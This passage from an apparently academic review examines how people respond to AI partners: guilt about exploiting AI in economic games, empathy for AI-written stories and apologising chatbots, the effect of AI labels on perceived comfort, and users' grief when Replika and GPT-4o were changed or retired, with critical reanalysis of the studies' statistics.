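In Japan, neither difference between human and AI partners was significant. The researchers also asked participants who had exploited a cooperative partner in either game to rate their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5, significantly more than the 0.7 average for those who had exploited an AI. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5 and felt about as guilty as those who had exploited a person.

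The abstract concludes that exploitation of AI is "absent in Japan", which is more than the data can support. Karpus and colleagues calculate that the two games together had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed there. In the trust game, the odds of cooperating with an AI were 0.65 times the odds of cooperating with a person, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 1.28. Starting from the 66% who cooperated with a person, the interval allows cooperation with an AI to be anywhere from

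0.33 × (0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 0.64, or 39%,

to

1.28 × (0.66 / 0.34) ≈ 2.48, or 71%.

So Japanese players may treat an AI no differently from a person, or exploit it considerably more.

The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger than the evidence that participants in Japan treated human and AI partners equally. In the trust game, the gap between human and AI partners was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States (*p* = 0.006). In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was in the same direction but not significant.

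The guilt ratings come only from people who chose to exploit their partner. If guilt deters people, those who would have felt the most guilt cooperated and never gave a rating. In the American trust game, only a quarter of second players exploited a person, but two thirds exploited an AI. The average rating of 1.5 for human partners therefore comes from a smaller group that was probably less prone to guilt, and the true gap in guilt between human and AI partners may be wider than the gap between the averages.

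Japanese participants also reported more anger and disappointment than Americans after exploiting a person, so they may feel worse about exploiting anyone. But the gap between the countries was larger for AI partners than for human ones. For guilt, this increase in the gap was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but not after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and knowledge of game theory (*p* = 0.072).

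These results count against Reeves and Nass's claim that the media equation holds for everyone. The Japanese data fit the claim better than the American data, although Reeves and Nass based it on research at an American university. Their evolutionary explanation makes the difference harder to account for, because people in both countries have the same evolved brains. If a cooperative partner triggered an automatic response, Americans should have felt it too. They may feel it and override it when they can make money, but then the response depends on what people have learned about machines, which can vary by country.

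It is not clear what the Japanese participants had learned. Karpus and colleagues mention the influence of animism and Buddhism, and a study in which more people in Japan than in the United States believed that robots can feel emotions. But they also cite a review of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan see robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. They use "culture" to mean only country of residence, which also covers differences in language and economic circumstances.

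Japanese players may also have cared more about their reputation, or been more inclined to imagine a person who would benefit from the AI's earnings, in which case they would feel guilty toward that person rather than the machine. Researchers could test the second explanation by repeating von Schenk's experiment in Japan. If Japanese players were still generous after reading that nobody would receive the machine's money, an imagined beneficiary could not be the reason.

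## The same words from a person and from an AI

As in the money games, researchers can keep conversations, personal stories and messages of comfort the same and change only who participants think produced them. If social cues alone trigger people's responses, as Reeves and Nass argue, their beliefs about the author should make no difference.

### A program or the student next door

In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) gave 130 undergraduates at Stanford the desert survival task that Nass and his colleagues had used to study computer teammates. The participants typed comments about each of the twelve items to a partner, who replied. Some believed the partner was a computer program, and the others believed it was a student they had just met, who was now in the next room. Both groups received replies from the same table of scripted comments.

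| | Partner believed to be a program | Partner believed to be a student |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| Seconds spent per comment | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Relationship and hostile statements | 2.8 | 11.9 |

Relationship statements included compliments, personal disclosures, advice and questions that deferred to the partner. One student wrote that they were thankful to have the partner along in the desert. People also got angrier at a partner they thought was human. When the scripted partner was bossy, assertive students who thought it was a person made nearly three hostile remarks on average, while equally assertive students who thought it was a program stayed calm when given the same orders.

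The fourfold difference in the last row is probably too large. Two coders, who did not know what each student had believed, read the transcripts and guessed the type of partner correctly 79% of the time. They then listed the kinds of remark that had guided their guesses, and the researchers built their categories from this list and counted them in the same transcripts. Any kind of remark that happened to be more common with a supposed human therefore had a better chance of being counted. The length of the comments doesn't have this problem, and there the difference is moderate:

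(34.9 − 27.9) / √((14.5² + 10.7²) / 2) ≈ 0.55 standard deviations.

The students may also have had practical reasons for saying less to a program, so the difference does not have to come from weaker feelings. Few would have expected a program in 2003 to appreciate a compliment, whereas the student next door might judge them and would probably see them again.

Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that mindless habit may have produced some social remarks in both groups, and that the wish to build a relationship produced the additional ones when the partner seemed human. That explanation would be partly consistent with CASA. But the 2.8 statements addressed to the program may not all have been social. The coders counted "Should be rated higher" as advice, though anyone doing the task might type that.

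### Stories from a narrator who does not exist

Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024) measured empathy directly in *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*. Their 985 online participants each wrote a story from their own lives, then read two similar ones, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, then running the older model GPT-3.5. Participants rated their empathy for each narrator by answering seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

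The researchers ran four studies. In two of them, the AI story came from a set that ChatGPT had written in advance. In the other two, ChatGPT wrote a new story in response to the participant's own. In one study of each kind, before participants rated the stories, the researchers told them who had written each one.

| Source of the AI story | Authors disclosed | Empathy for human narrator | Empathy for AI narrator |
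|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | No | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Stock | Yes | 4.10 | 3.61 |
| Written for the participant | No | 3.96 | 4.30 |
| Written for the participant | Yes | 3.93 | 4.02 |

According to the abstract, people empathized more with the human stories "in almost all conditions", but they did so in only two of the four. When ChatGPT had responded to the participant's own story and participants didn't know it, they empathized clearly more with the AI narrator than with the human one. This comparison favoured ChatGPT, because the human authors had never read the participant's story. A fairer comparison would also ask a person to write a story in reply.

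The effect of disclosure is easier to interpret. It lowered empathy for the AI narrators and hardly changed empathy for the human ones. Taking the change for human narrators as a baseline, the effect was

stock: (3.61 − 3.83) − (4.10 − 4.01) = −0.31 points

written for the participant: (4.02 − 4.30) − (3.93 − 3.96) = −0.25 points.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to the studies with and without disclosure, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But a less sympathetic group is unlikely to explain the drop, because ratings of the human stories held steady.

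Most of the empathy remained after disclosure, and people who knew that an AI had written a story for them still gave its narrator 4.02 out of 5. This is weaker support for the media equation than it first seems, because they were rating a character, and readers have always felt for people who don't exist. A language model has no chest, so when it writes about a pain in its chest, the narrator is fictional. One participant wrote that the story was not genuine, but that "as a work of fiction I can immerse myself in it". Someone can pity Anna Karenina without pitying Tolstoy, and can likewise feel for the narrator without feeling anything for ChatGPT. This is Dourish's objection about confusing a medium with its content.

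Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate how their empathy would change if an AI had written all the stories, from 1 (a lot less) to 4 (a lot more). The average was about 1.85 when authorship was not disclosed and 2.16 when it was. Both averages are below the midpoint of 2.5, so both groups expected, on average, to empathize less. The researchers describe the difference as a greater willingness to empathize with AI when its authorship is disclosed, but people who had knowingly read an AI story just expected a smaller loss of empathy, perhaps because they had found that the story could still move them.

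### A chatbot that blames the dust

In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot described its own hardship. The 244 online participants worked with it to label 20 pictures, deciding for instance whether an animal was a cat or an owl. The chatbot got the first twelve right and the last eight wrong, then apologized and said it had to work long hours in a dusty place with poor cooling. Tsumura and Yamada's scheduling robot also made mistakes, but it gave its users no reason to feel sorry for it.

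The researchers varied three features of the chatbot, which gave eight versions:

- **Identity:** it was called "Jamie" and had a picture of a human silhouette, or it was called "AI-Bot-002" and had a picture of a robot.
- **Emotional expression:** it expressed sadness and self-blame, or it only stated the causes of its errors.
- **Non-verbal expression:** it used emojis or it didn't.

All the participants had read that they would be talking to an AI, so "human identity" in this experiment means only a name and a picture. The experiment can show which features make people kinder to a chatbot, but not how that kindness compares with what they would show a human colleague who gave the same excuse.

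Affective empathy averaged 4.77 on a seven-point scale when the chatbot expressed feelings and 3.26 when it did not. The human name and picture had a smaller effect, raising the average from 3.71 to 4.34. Both features also increased cognitive empathy. Emojis had no significant effect on either kind of empathy.

The researchers scored every message from 1 to 9 for how much emotional support it gave the chatbot. All three features increased these scores, but typical scores were low. The published averages are logarithms. Converted back, a typical score was about 10^0.48 ≈ 3.0 with the emotional chatbot and 10^0.35 ≈ 2.2 with the factual one, and a score from 1 to 3 means that a message offered no emotional support. The typical score reached about 4.4 only when the chatbot had all three features. That is in the range for limited support, such as telling the chatbot not to worry because everyone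 makes mistakes.

Emojis had the largest effect of the three on comforting, but they did not clearly increase empathy. Li and colleagues suggest that emojis can trigger social habits without conscious thought, as CASA would predict. Alternatively, people may match the tone of whoever they are writing to, and the researchers may have scored a warmer tone as more supportive. Under either explanation, people can say kind things to a chatbot without feeling much for it.

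### Did empathy cause the comforting?

Li and colleagues conclude that a human identity and emotional language made people more supportive by making them more empathetic. They base this on a *mediation analysis*, which divides the effect of a feature into a part that runs through empathy and a part that doesn't:

total effect = *a* × *b* + *c*.

Here *a* is how much the feature raises empathy, *b* is how much support rises with empathy when the features stay the same, and *c* is whatever effect of the feature is left over, called the direct effect. With two kinds of empathy, there are two products to add. For the effects on comforting, the published estimates give

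emotional language: 0.40 (affective) + 0.27 (cognitive) + 0.03 (direct) = 0.70

human name and picture: 0.18 (affective) + 0.11 (cognitive) + 0.21 (direct) = 0.50.

On these figures, empathy accounts for almost the whole effect of emotional language. The researchers say that affective empathy also "fully mediated" the effect of the name and picture, because the direct effect was not significant. But the estimated direct effect is larger than the estimated effect through affective empathy. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect is −0.10 to 0.53, so it is quite possible that a human name also works in some other way.

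A more basic difficulty is that *b*, the link between empathy and comforting, is only a correlation. The researchers assigned the features at random, so differences in empathy between the groups are effects of the features. But they did not randomly assign empathy, so a third factor could produce its link with comforting. For example, people who enjoy playing along with a chatbot's story might both comfort it and tick "compassionate" afterwards.

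The order of events makes this problem worse, because participants filled in the empathy questionnaire after the conversation in which they had comforted the chatbot or ignored it. Someone who has just told a chatbot not to worry may conclude that they must have felt sorry for it. In that case, emotional language would have led to comforting, which then raised the empathy score, but the analysis could have produced much the same numbers as if empathy had led to comforting. The researchers could have tested this by measuring empathy before participants had a chance to reply. Better still, they could have asked some people to imagine the chatbot's situation and others to stay detached, which would have varied empathy separately from the chatbot's features.

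Participants' written reasons partly support the researchers. Twenty-eight gave empathy as a reason they were willing to help. One of them felt empathy for the AI and annoyance at whoever had failed to clean its workspace. Another wanted to make the chatbot feel better while knowing that "it can't really feel emotions". Those who refused to comfort it mostly said it was just a program.

### Being comforted by an AI

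Feeling better because of something an AI wrote is different from feeling for the AI. A widow may find comfort in a kind letter without feeling sorry for the person who sent it. In research on comforting messages, the participant has the problem, and the AI acts as a friend or counsellor. The results therefore concern whether people accept an AI in a human role, and can't show whether anyone would pity it.

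In an experiment reported in *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers labelled some of the AI's replies as human and some of the human replies as AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

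*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told that a person had written theirs. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. Among participants told that their reply came from a person, those who more strongly suspected that the writer had used AI gave lower ratings.

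Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies as a class project, using a newer model. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. In the 272 cases Zhao analysed, labelling the reply as human raised empathy ratings by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The write-up gives two different sets of averages, but both favour the human label. The original effect of 0.34 means that a random person shown the human label would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

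How much the label matters depends on what the message expresses. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of the co-authors works, reports that the label made almost no difference when the reply focused on understanding the person's emotions, but mattered more when the reply emphasized sharing those emotions or caring about the person. This makes sense if people judge messages by what they think an AI is capable of. A program may correctly recognize that someone is grieving, but if it feels nothing, it is saying something false when it writes "my heart aches for you."

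Some of the effect may come from a general distrust of AI, though, rather than from anything to do with empathy. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that people rated medical advice as more empathic when they thought it came from a human rather than an AI (*d* = 0.27), but also as more reliable (*d* = 0.28). Distrust could lower both ratings. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so they weren't rating the AI lower on everything.

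### Judging comfort meant for someone else

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, question whether the label matters much. Their participants rated advice for a friend facing a break-up. People had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half, and the labels did not depend on the real author. Participants in both experiments (641 and 500 people) rated the AI's texts higher for overall quality, understanding and motivation to help, whichever label they saw.

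In the first experiment, the label had no significant effect on any of the four ratings. In the second, the AI label lowered the ratings for overall quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of 5) and emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41), the degree to which the author seemed to share the friend's feelings or experience. Festor and colleagues conclude that the wording of a message matters more than who people think wrote it.

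They are probably right about that, but their data suggest that the label had a small effect. They counted results as significant only if the *p*-value was below 0.01, and the label's effect on motivational empathy in the second experiment narrowly missed this threshold (*p* = 0.012). In the first experiment, the averages for all four ratings were lower with the AI label than with the human one, for both kinds of author. The researchers excluded about 31% of the original participants in that experiment because they could not correctly recall their instructions, and some of those who remained may also have paid little attention to the label. For the second experiment, the researchers put the label on every page with an icon, and its effect became clearer.

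The effect might also be weaker here because the participants were judging advice for somebody else, so they didn't need anyone to care about them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also used outside judges, who preferred the AI's messages even to those of trained crisis responders when the messages were labelled as written by an AI or a person. Someone who has just lost a parent may care more about whether a person wrote the message.

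### Choosing a person but rating the AI higher

Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot, and can choose between them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four studies in which participants chose between a human and an AI, both truthfully labeled. On average, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time. But they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

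In the most realistic of the four, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. Hours later, most of them came back and read two replies, one to a situation for which they had chosen a human and one to a situation for which they had chosen the AI. They rated the AI's reply 0.26 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale.

The researchers call this a paradox, but it is a mild one. Around four in ten choices went to the AI, so most people were not avoiding it. Participants also decided which situations went to the AI and which to a human, so the two replies were about different things. Someone might tell a human about a friend's death and the AI about an annoying meeting, and a good reply about the death is much harder to write. The human replies came from paid strangers who knew nothing about the participant beyond a short description.

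Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many preferred to wait for the human. Some chose to wait just so that a person would read about their experience, even though they would get no reply, so the quality of the reply can't have been their reason.

### Comfort without belief

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Almost all of them (16 to 20 people, by the researchers' definition) regarded an AI's empathy as a simulation. Most said that an AI can't share a person's feelings or really care about the person, and saw this as the main difference from human empathy.

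They still valued the chatbots' detailed grasp of their situation, useful advice and lack of judgement. This led some to reveal things they would otherwise have kept private. One user described a kind of voluntary pretence, in which "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the empathy is real. The interviews show that someone can accept comfort from an AI without thinking that it has any feelings. But the researchers recruited only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot, so we can't tell from the interviews how common this attitude is.

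This helps to explain why the AI label reduces comfort but doesn't eliminate it. Good advice is useful whoever gives it, and the label mainly removes the belief that somebody cares. Sympathy for an AI has no comparable practical component. People who think nobody is there to suffer lose their main reason to feel sorry, though they may still respond to the words, as they do to fiction.

The evidence on sympathy is also weaker. Shen's participants felt for invented narrators, and Li's study had no human to compare with the chatbot. Researchers could combine the two designs by having everyone read the same apology about dust and long hours and telling half of them that Jamie is a person working in a badly cooled office.

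## Grief when a companion chatbot is changed or withdrawn

The people who read comforting messages in those experiments had no history with the author. Outside the laboratory, many people talk to the same chatbot for months. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet interact socially with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, some of its users grieve publicly online, and researchers have analysed tens of thousands of their posts.

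Grief is not the same as empathy. A girl whose best friend moves to another city misses her, and may also be furious with the friend's parents for moving and worry that her friend will be lonely at the new school. Only the worry is empathy, because only it is about what the friend is going through. Similarly, someone who loses a chatbot may miss it, be angry with the company, or feel sorry for the chatbot. Missing a chatbot as one would miss a person fits the media equation, but it isn't empathy. Anger at the company is anger at the people who run it, so it isn't evidence for the media equation or for empathy with the chatbot.

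### Replika, February 2023

The app Replika gives each user an AI companion that can act as a friend, partner or spouse. Users grew attached to their companions well before today's fluent language models. Scientific American describes an analysis of nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021. In several of them, users said their companion was better than real-world friends because it listened and didn't judge.

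On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before 1 February return to the old version.

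Some users called their chatbots "lobotomized", according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* The word describes an injury to the chatbot, but people also use it for software that has got worse.

### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that OpenAI launched in May 2024 and used as the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would let users with a paid Plus subscription keep using GPT-4o, according to Al Jazeera's *Women with AI 'boyfriends' mourn lost love after 'cold' ChatGPT upgrade*.

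On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so. The company said it had earlier brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as "creative ideation" to another model, and because they liked its conversational style. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company's main reason for the retirement was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* cites a report that the difficulty of limiting the model's potential harms also contributed to the decision.

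After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, programmers could still use the model through OpenAI's interface for developers. But Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that four days later OpenAI withdrew the version that had been updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so users who followed their companion there did not find quite the same one.

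### Mourning a companion, a pet or a brand

De Freitas and his co-authors asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn, and how disappointed they would be, if each of seven things ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. Users rated both from 0 to 100.

| Imagined loss | Mourning | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 74.8 | 81.4 |
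| Replika | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Brand | 46.6 | 63.8 |

Participants expected to mourn their Replika more than anything else on the list except the pet. They expected to be as disappointed at losing their favourite app (75.4) as at losing their Replika, so the mourning scores seem to measure something besides the annoyance of losing a useful product.

A score of 64 looks high, but these people also gave 47 to a brand. If the brand score is a baseline for how freely they used the word "mourn", then the extra mourning for a Replika was

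(64.0 − 46.6) / (74.8 − 46.6) ≈ 0.62

of the extra mourning for a pet.

The list included no people, so these results can't support the abstract's description of the reactions to the real change as "typical of losing a partner in human relationships".

The questions also don't cover what happens to the chatbot. Participants rated whether they would mourn the loss and whether life "would have less meaning for me". These are reasonable questions about grief, but someone could give both the highest rating without thinking that a Replika feels anything.

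In two further experiments, users of various companion apps imagined that their companion had been updated or had stayed the same. In the first, with 320 people, mourning averaged 50.6 when the companion became cold and rejected them, 39.0 when they also had the option of going back to the old version, and 8.5 when nothing changed. In the second, with 302 people, the updates were improvements. Mourning averaged 21.4 when the companion merely understood language better, but 40.0 when it could now talk to thousands of people at once and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. Participants in that last group mourned their own place in the relationship, since the chatbot itself had come to no harm and had become more capable.

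### What Replika users posted

De Freitas and colleagues also collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software classified each post by its tone and main emotion. Posts rose from 93 a day before 3 February to 374 a day afterwards, and the share that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%. No similar rise occurred at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update.

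After the change, the software classified about 43 posts a day as sad, 30 as angry and 29 as disgusted. That is 12% sad and 16% angry or disgusted. The researchers then read 100 of the "sad" posts and found that 60 linked sadness to changes in the Replika, and 40 to having lost it altogether. If those 100 are typical, then sadness about losing the companion appeared in roughly

0.116 × 0.40 ≈ 4.6%

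of all posts. The true share is somewhat higher, because people can grieve in a post that the software classified as angry.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%), and posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 (0.10%) to 321 (3.3%). These users had paid for the relationship, so wanting a refund doesn't show that they weren't also heartbroken.

A later version of the research also covered the switch to GPT-5. It used 54,861 posts and seven surveys of 1,452 people, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that both changes provoked a backlash, but that Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that the companion's whole personality had gone. This would be expected if the reaction depends on the relationship, since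 people sign up to Replika for company and to ChatGPT for many other reasons. ChatGPT users may also have been less sad because GPT-4o came back almost at once, whereas Replika users waited seven weeks.

### What GPT-4o users posted

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, about half in Japanese and half in English. Naito and a language model each assigned every post to one of six categories, and Naito settled the disagreements. Attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The paper reports a Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance) of 0.82, but it also reports disagreement on 27 of the 150 posts, so 82% is the raw agreement and κ would be about 0.7 with these categories.

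Naito attributes the gap between the Japanese and English posts to a more interdependent sense of self in Japan. The gap resembles the result of the money games, in which Japanese players reported more guilt than Americans about exploiting an AI. But nearly a third of the English posts were unclassifiable, often because they were memes or in-jokes, and some of those may also have been expressions of sadness.

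A larger analysis, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covered 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two people read every post and found attachment in 27% and dependence on the model for work in 13%, with some posts showing both. The 27% depends on which codes count as attachment, since one code listed under relationships, for treating the model as more than a tool, applied to 33% of the posts by itself.

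Lai also searched the posts for two sets of words. By the published rates, about 16% of posts used words about rights, choice and consent, and about 14% used words about grief, friendship and betrayal. Posts in which people complained of having no choice were about twice as likely as others to include the rights words (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to include the grief words. This suggests that people objected to two separate things, losing the model and the way OpenAI had imposed the loss.

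Wu's data cover the longest period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and include 61,846 posts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini classified the 57,419 posts that were clear enough. About 15% gave trust, emotional support or an established bond as a reason for keeping GPT-4o. About 22% demanded that OpenAI explain itself, apologize or otherwise take responsibility.

| Posts | Missing the companion | Anger at the company, or demands on it | Concern for the chatbot |
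|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, after the change (De Freitas and colleagues) | 12% sad | 16% angry or disgusted | Not measured |
| GPT-4o, first two days (Naito) | 58% attachment | 10% attacks or criticism of the platform | Not measured |
| GPT-4o, first nine days (Lai) | 27% attachment | 16% language of rights and choice | Not measured |
| GPT-4o, eight months (Wu) | 15% cite the bond | 22% demand accountability | At most 6% demand better treatment |

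The percentages within a column are not comparable because the categories differ too much. Naito put each post in a single category and chose the more emotional one in doubtful cases, which inflates the 58%. Wu counted attachment only where the writer gave it as a reason, so "I miss 4o" did not count. The second column is also imprecise, because an angry post is not always angry at the company and a polite request for an explanation is not anger. Still, every analysis found a good deal of both attachment and protest against the company.

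### Concern for the chatbot itself

The 6% comes from Wu's "Rights and Welfare" category, which has 3,371 posts. The category includes claims about the moral status and ethical treatment of AI, but also about users' rights and the social recognition of relationships with AI, so the share that asked for better treatment of the model must be smaller, possibly much smaller. Nobody has yet checked the coding of these demands against human readers. The figure also excludes people who expressed pity without demanding anything.

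In Wu's other categories, about 20% of posts asked OpenAI to restore or maintain access to GPT-4o, but fewer than 2% asked for its long-term preservation or for a way to run it independently. This is also a hint that few posters were worried about the model's own fate, since someone who was would presumably want it preserved even if nobody could talk to it. But a person who writes "keep 4o" may care about preservation too and mention only access, because keeping the model in use would also save it.

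It is hard to tell whether individual posts express sympathy for the chatbot or sadness at the user's own loss. One user in Lai's collection wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to a companion called Hugh, which could be for Hugh's sake or the user's own. Another asked people not to hate GPT-5, saying OpenAI's greed was not its fault. That does sound like sympathy for a machine, even though GPT-5 had replaced the favourite model. The plea in Lai's title not to "kill" the model is as hard to interpret as the Israeli students' calling a robot arm "dead".

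Signs of consideration also appear outside the protests. INGENIO, a Spanish research institute, reports that many participants in a study of AI relationships credited their AI partners with a will of their own, and even asked the partners' permission before taking part, without being prompted. But like leaving a robot on because it has asked, this shows respect for a supposed wish more clearly than it shows pity.

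People's grief also depends on what they think has happened to the chatbot. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), based on five Reddit communities, found that users distinguish the companion from the company's infrastructure, which lets them blame the company while remaining loyal to the companion. This distinction leaves open whether a companion rebuilt on another service is the same one or a replacement. After the company behind the Soulmate app shut it down, many of the 58 users whom Jaime Banks surveyed described a death, literal or metaphorical, and many tried to recreate their companion on another service. But a GPT-4o user whom Lai quotes wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

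### Who posts and who doesn't

People who post under a hashtag calling for a model to be saved are not typical of its users. In Lai's data, 381 accounts wrote all the posts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. In Wu's, 6,270 accounts wrote nearly ten posts each on average. The percentages of posts therefore don't show how common a reaction was among GPT-4o users, some of whom accepted the change without comment. Those who posted were also writing for an audience, which may find grief more persuasive than a complaint about workflow.

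Researchers can also introduce this selection when they choose what to study. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms and found that anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and grief rose on Reddit as these took effect. But unless users had lost access completely, the researchers included an event only if users were already known to have reacted badly, so some rise in distress was built into the sample. The comparison among events is more informative. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed features that people used to maintain the relationship, which again points to attachment.

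Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* covers a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans who use AI socially, so its results don't depend on who chose to post online. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot, 40% would miss it a bit and 36% would not miss it at all. These users make up 27% of adults online, so about 6.5% of online adults would miss it a lot, which is far more people than the few thousand accounts that protested. The question was about losing such conversations altogether, though, and people who could switch to another chatbot might miss a particular one less.

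### Months of conversation and ten minutes in a laboratory

In a survey of 101 people from Replika forums, De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. The students in Wales who spent five days with a Cozmo robot felt no closer to it than before. Deep attachment probably takes longer to form than a laboratory session, but comparing these two groups doesn't show that it takes months, because the Replika users had chosen their chatbot while the students were given their robot by researchers. Anyone who got bored with Replika had also probably left the forums, which makes the remaining users a poor test of the idea that social responses fade as the novelty wears off.

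Some feeling of loss can arise quickly. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end. The warning helped most among those who were more strongly attached, so attachment was already affecting how people responded.

People can feel empathy without a long relationship. They feel sorry for strangers, and eight participants in the German switch-off experiment said they felt sorry for a robot they had met about ten minutes earlier. Such short experiments provide some evidence of pity without attachment. Long-term users of companion chatbots have a great deal to lose, and researchers have mostly asked them about that loss. This research therefore provides strong evidence of attachment but very little about pity.

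Long relationships may increase both. In Wu's data, 41% of the posts about rights and welfare also cited the bond with GPT-4o, compared with 15% of all posts. But that category mixes concern for AI with concern for its users, so the link may only mean that attached people defend their own relationships.

Researchers could separate the desire for companionship from concern for the companion by asking users to choose between two outcomes. In one, the company deletes their companion but gives them a copy they could never tell apart from it. In the other, the original keeps running, but they can never talk to it again. Someone who mainly wants the companionship should take the copy, and someone concerned for the companion should let the original continue. If the choice were about a friend, most people would presumably want the friend to live.

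## Why people respond to machines they know are machines

Replika users knew their companions were software, and the participants in London knew the woman they were shocking was a computer character, but many of them were still upset. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. In the original CASA account, social cues trigger habits people learned with other people, whatever they believe about the machine. A revised version adds that people also learn habits for dealing with machines, and that some cues are stronger than others. Research on mind perception suggests that people care about a machine to the extent that they think it can feel. People may also treat a robot as they treat a character in a play, feeling for the character while knowing the robot is a machine.

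### Habits triggered by cues

*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) describes mindless responses in terms of *scripts*. A script is a person's knowledge of how a familiar kind of encounter, such as ordering a beer, goes. In the original account, social cues from a computer are enough to make people apply the scripts they use with other humans.

It seems to take very little for people to respond socially to a machine. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, an early CASA paper, reports that computer-literate people found a computer's praise more valid and friendlier when it praised another computer's performance than when it praised its own. They also treated different voices as different agents. Mindless responses also extend beyond social habits. Nass and Moon report that people thought a television set labeled a "specialist" provided better content than one labeled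 a "generalist", apparently because they accepted the label without reconsidering it.

On this account, people who get the same cues should respond in the same way whether or not they think the machine has feelings. Unlike the others, this account also predicts that attention matters. If treating a computer as a mere tool takes effort, people who are tired or distracted should pity a robot more than people who can concentrate on it.

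Nass and Moon require an object to have "enough cues" but don't say how many are enough. Gambino and colleagues point out that the threshold varies with the person and the situation. Unless researchers can measure the threshold independently, a defender of the theory can explain any result by saying that the machine had enough cues or too few.

Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, mention two results that suggest people respond less mindlessly than the theory requires. Some participants in a study by Fischer and colleagues laughed when a robot greeted them, and Mou and Xu found that people showed a different personality to a chatbot than to humans. The laughter is weak evidence, because someone can return a greeting automatically and then find it funny. The difference in personality is harder to explain by cues alone, unless the chatbot gave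 different cues from the humans.

### Habits learned from machines

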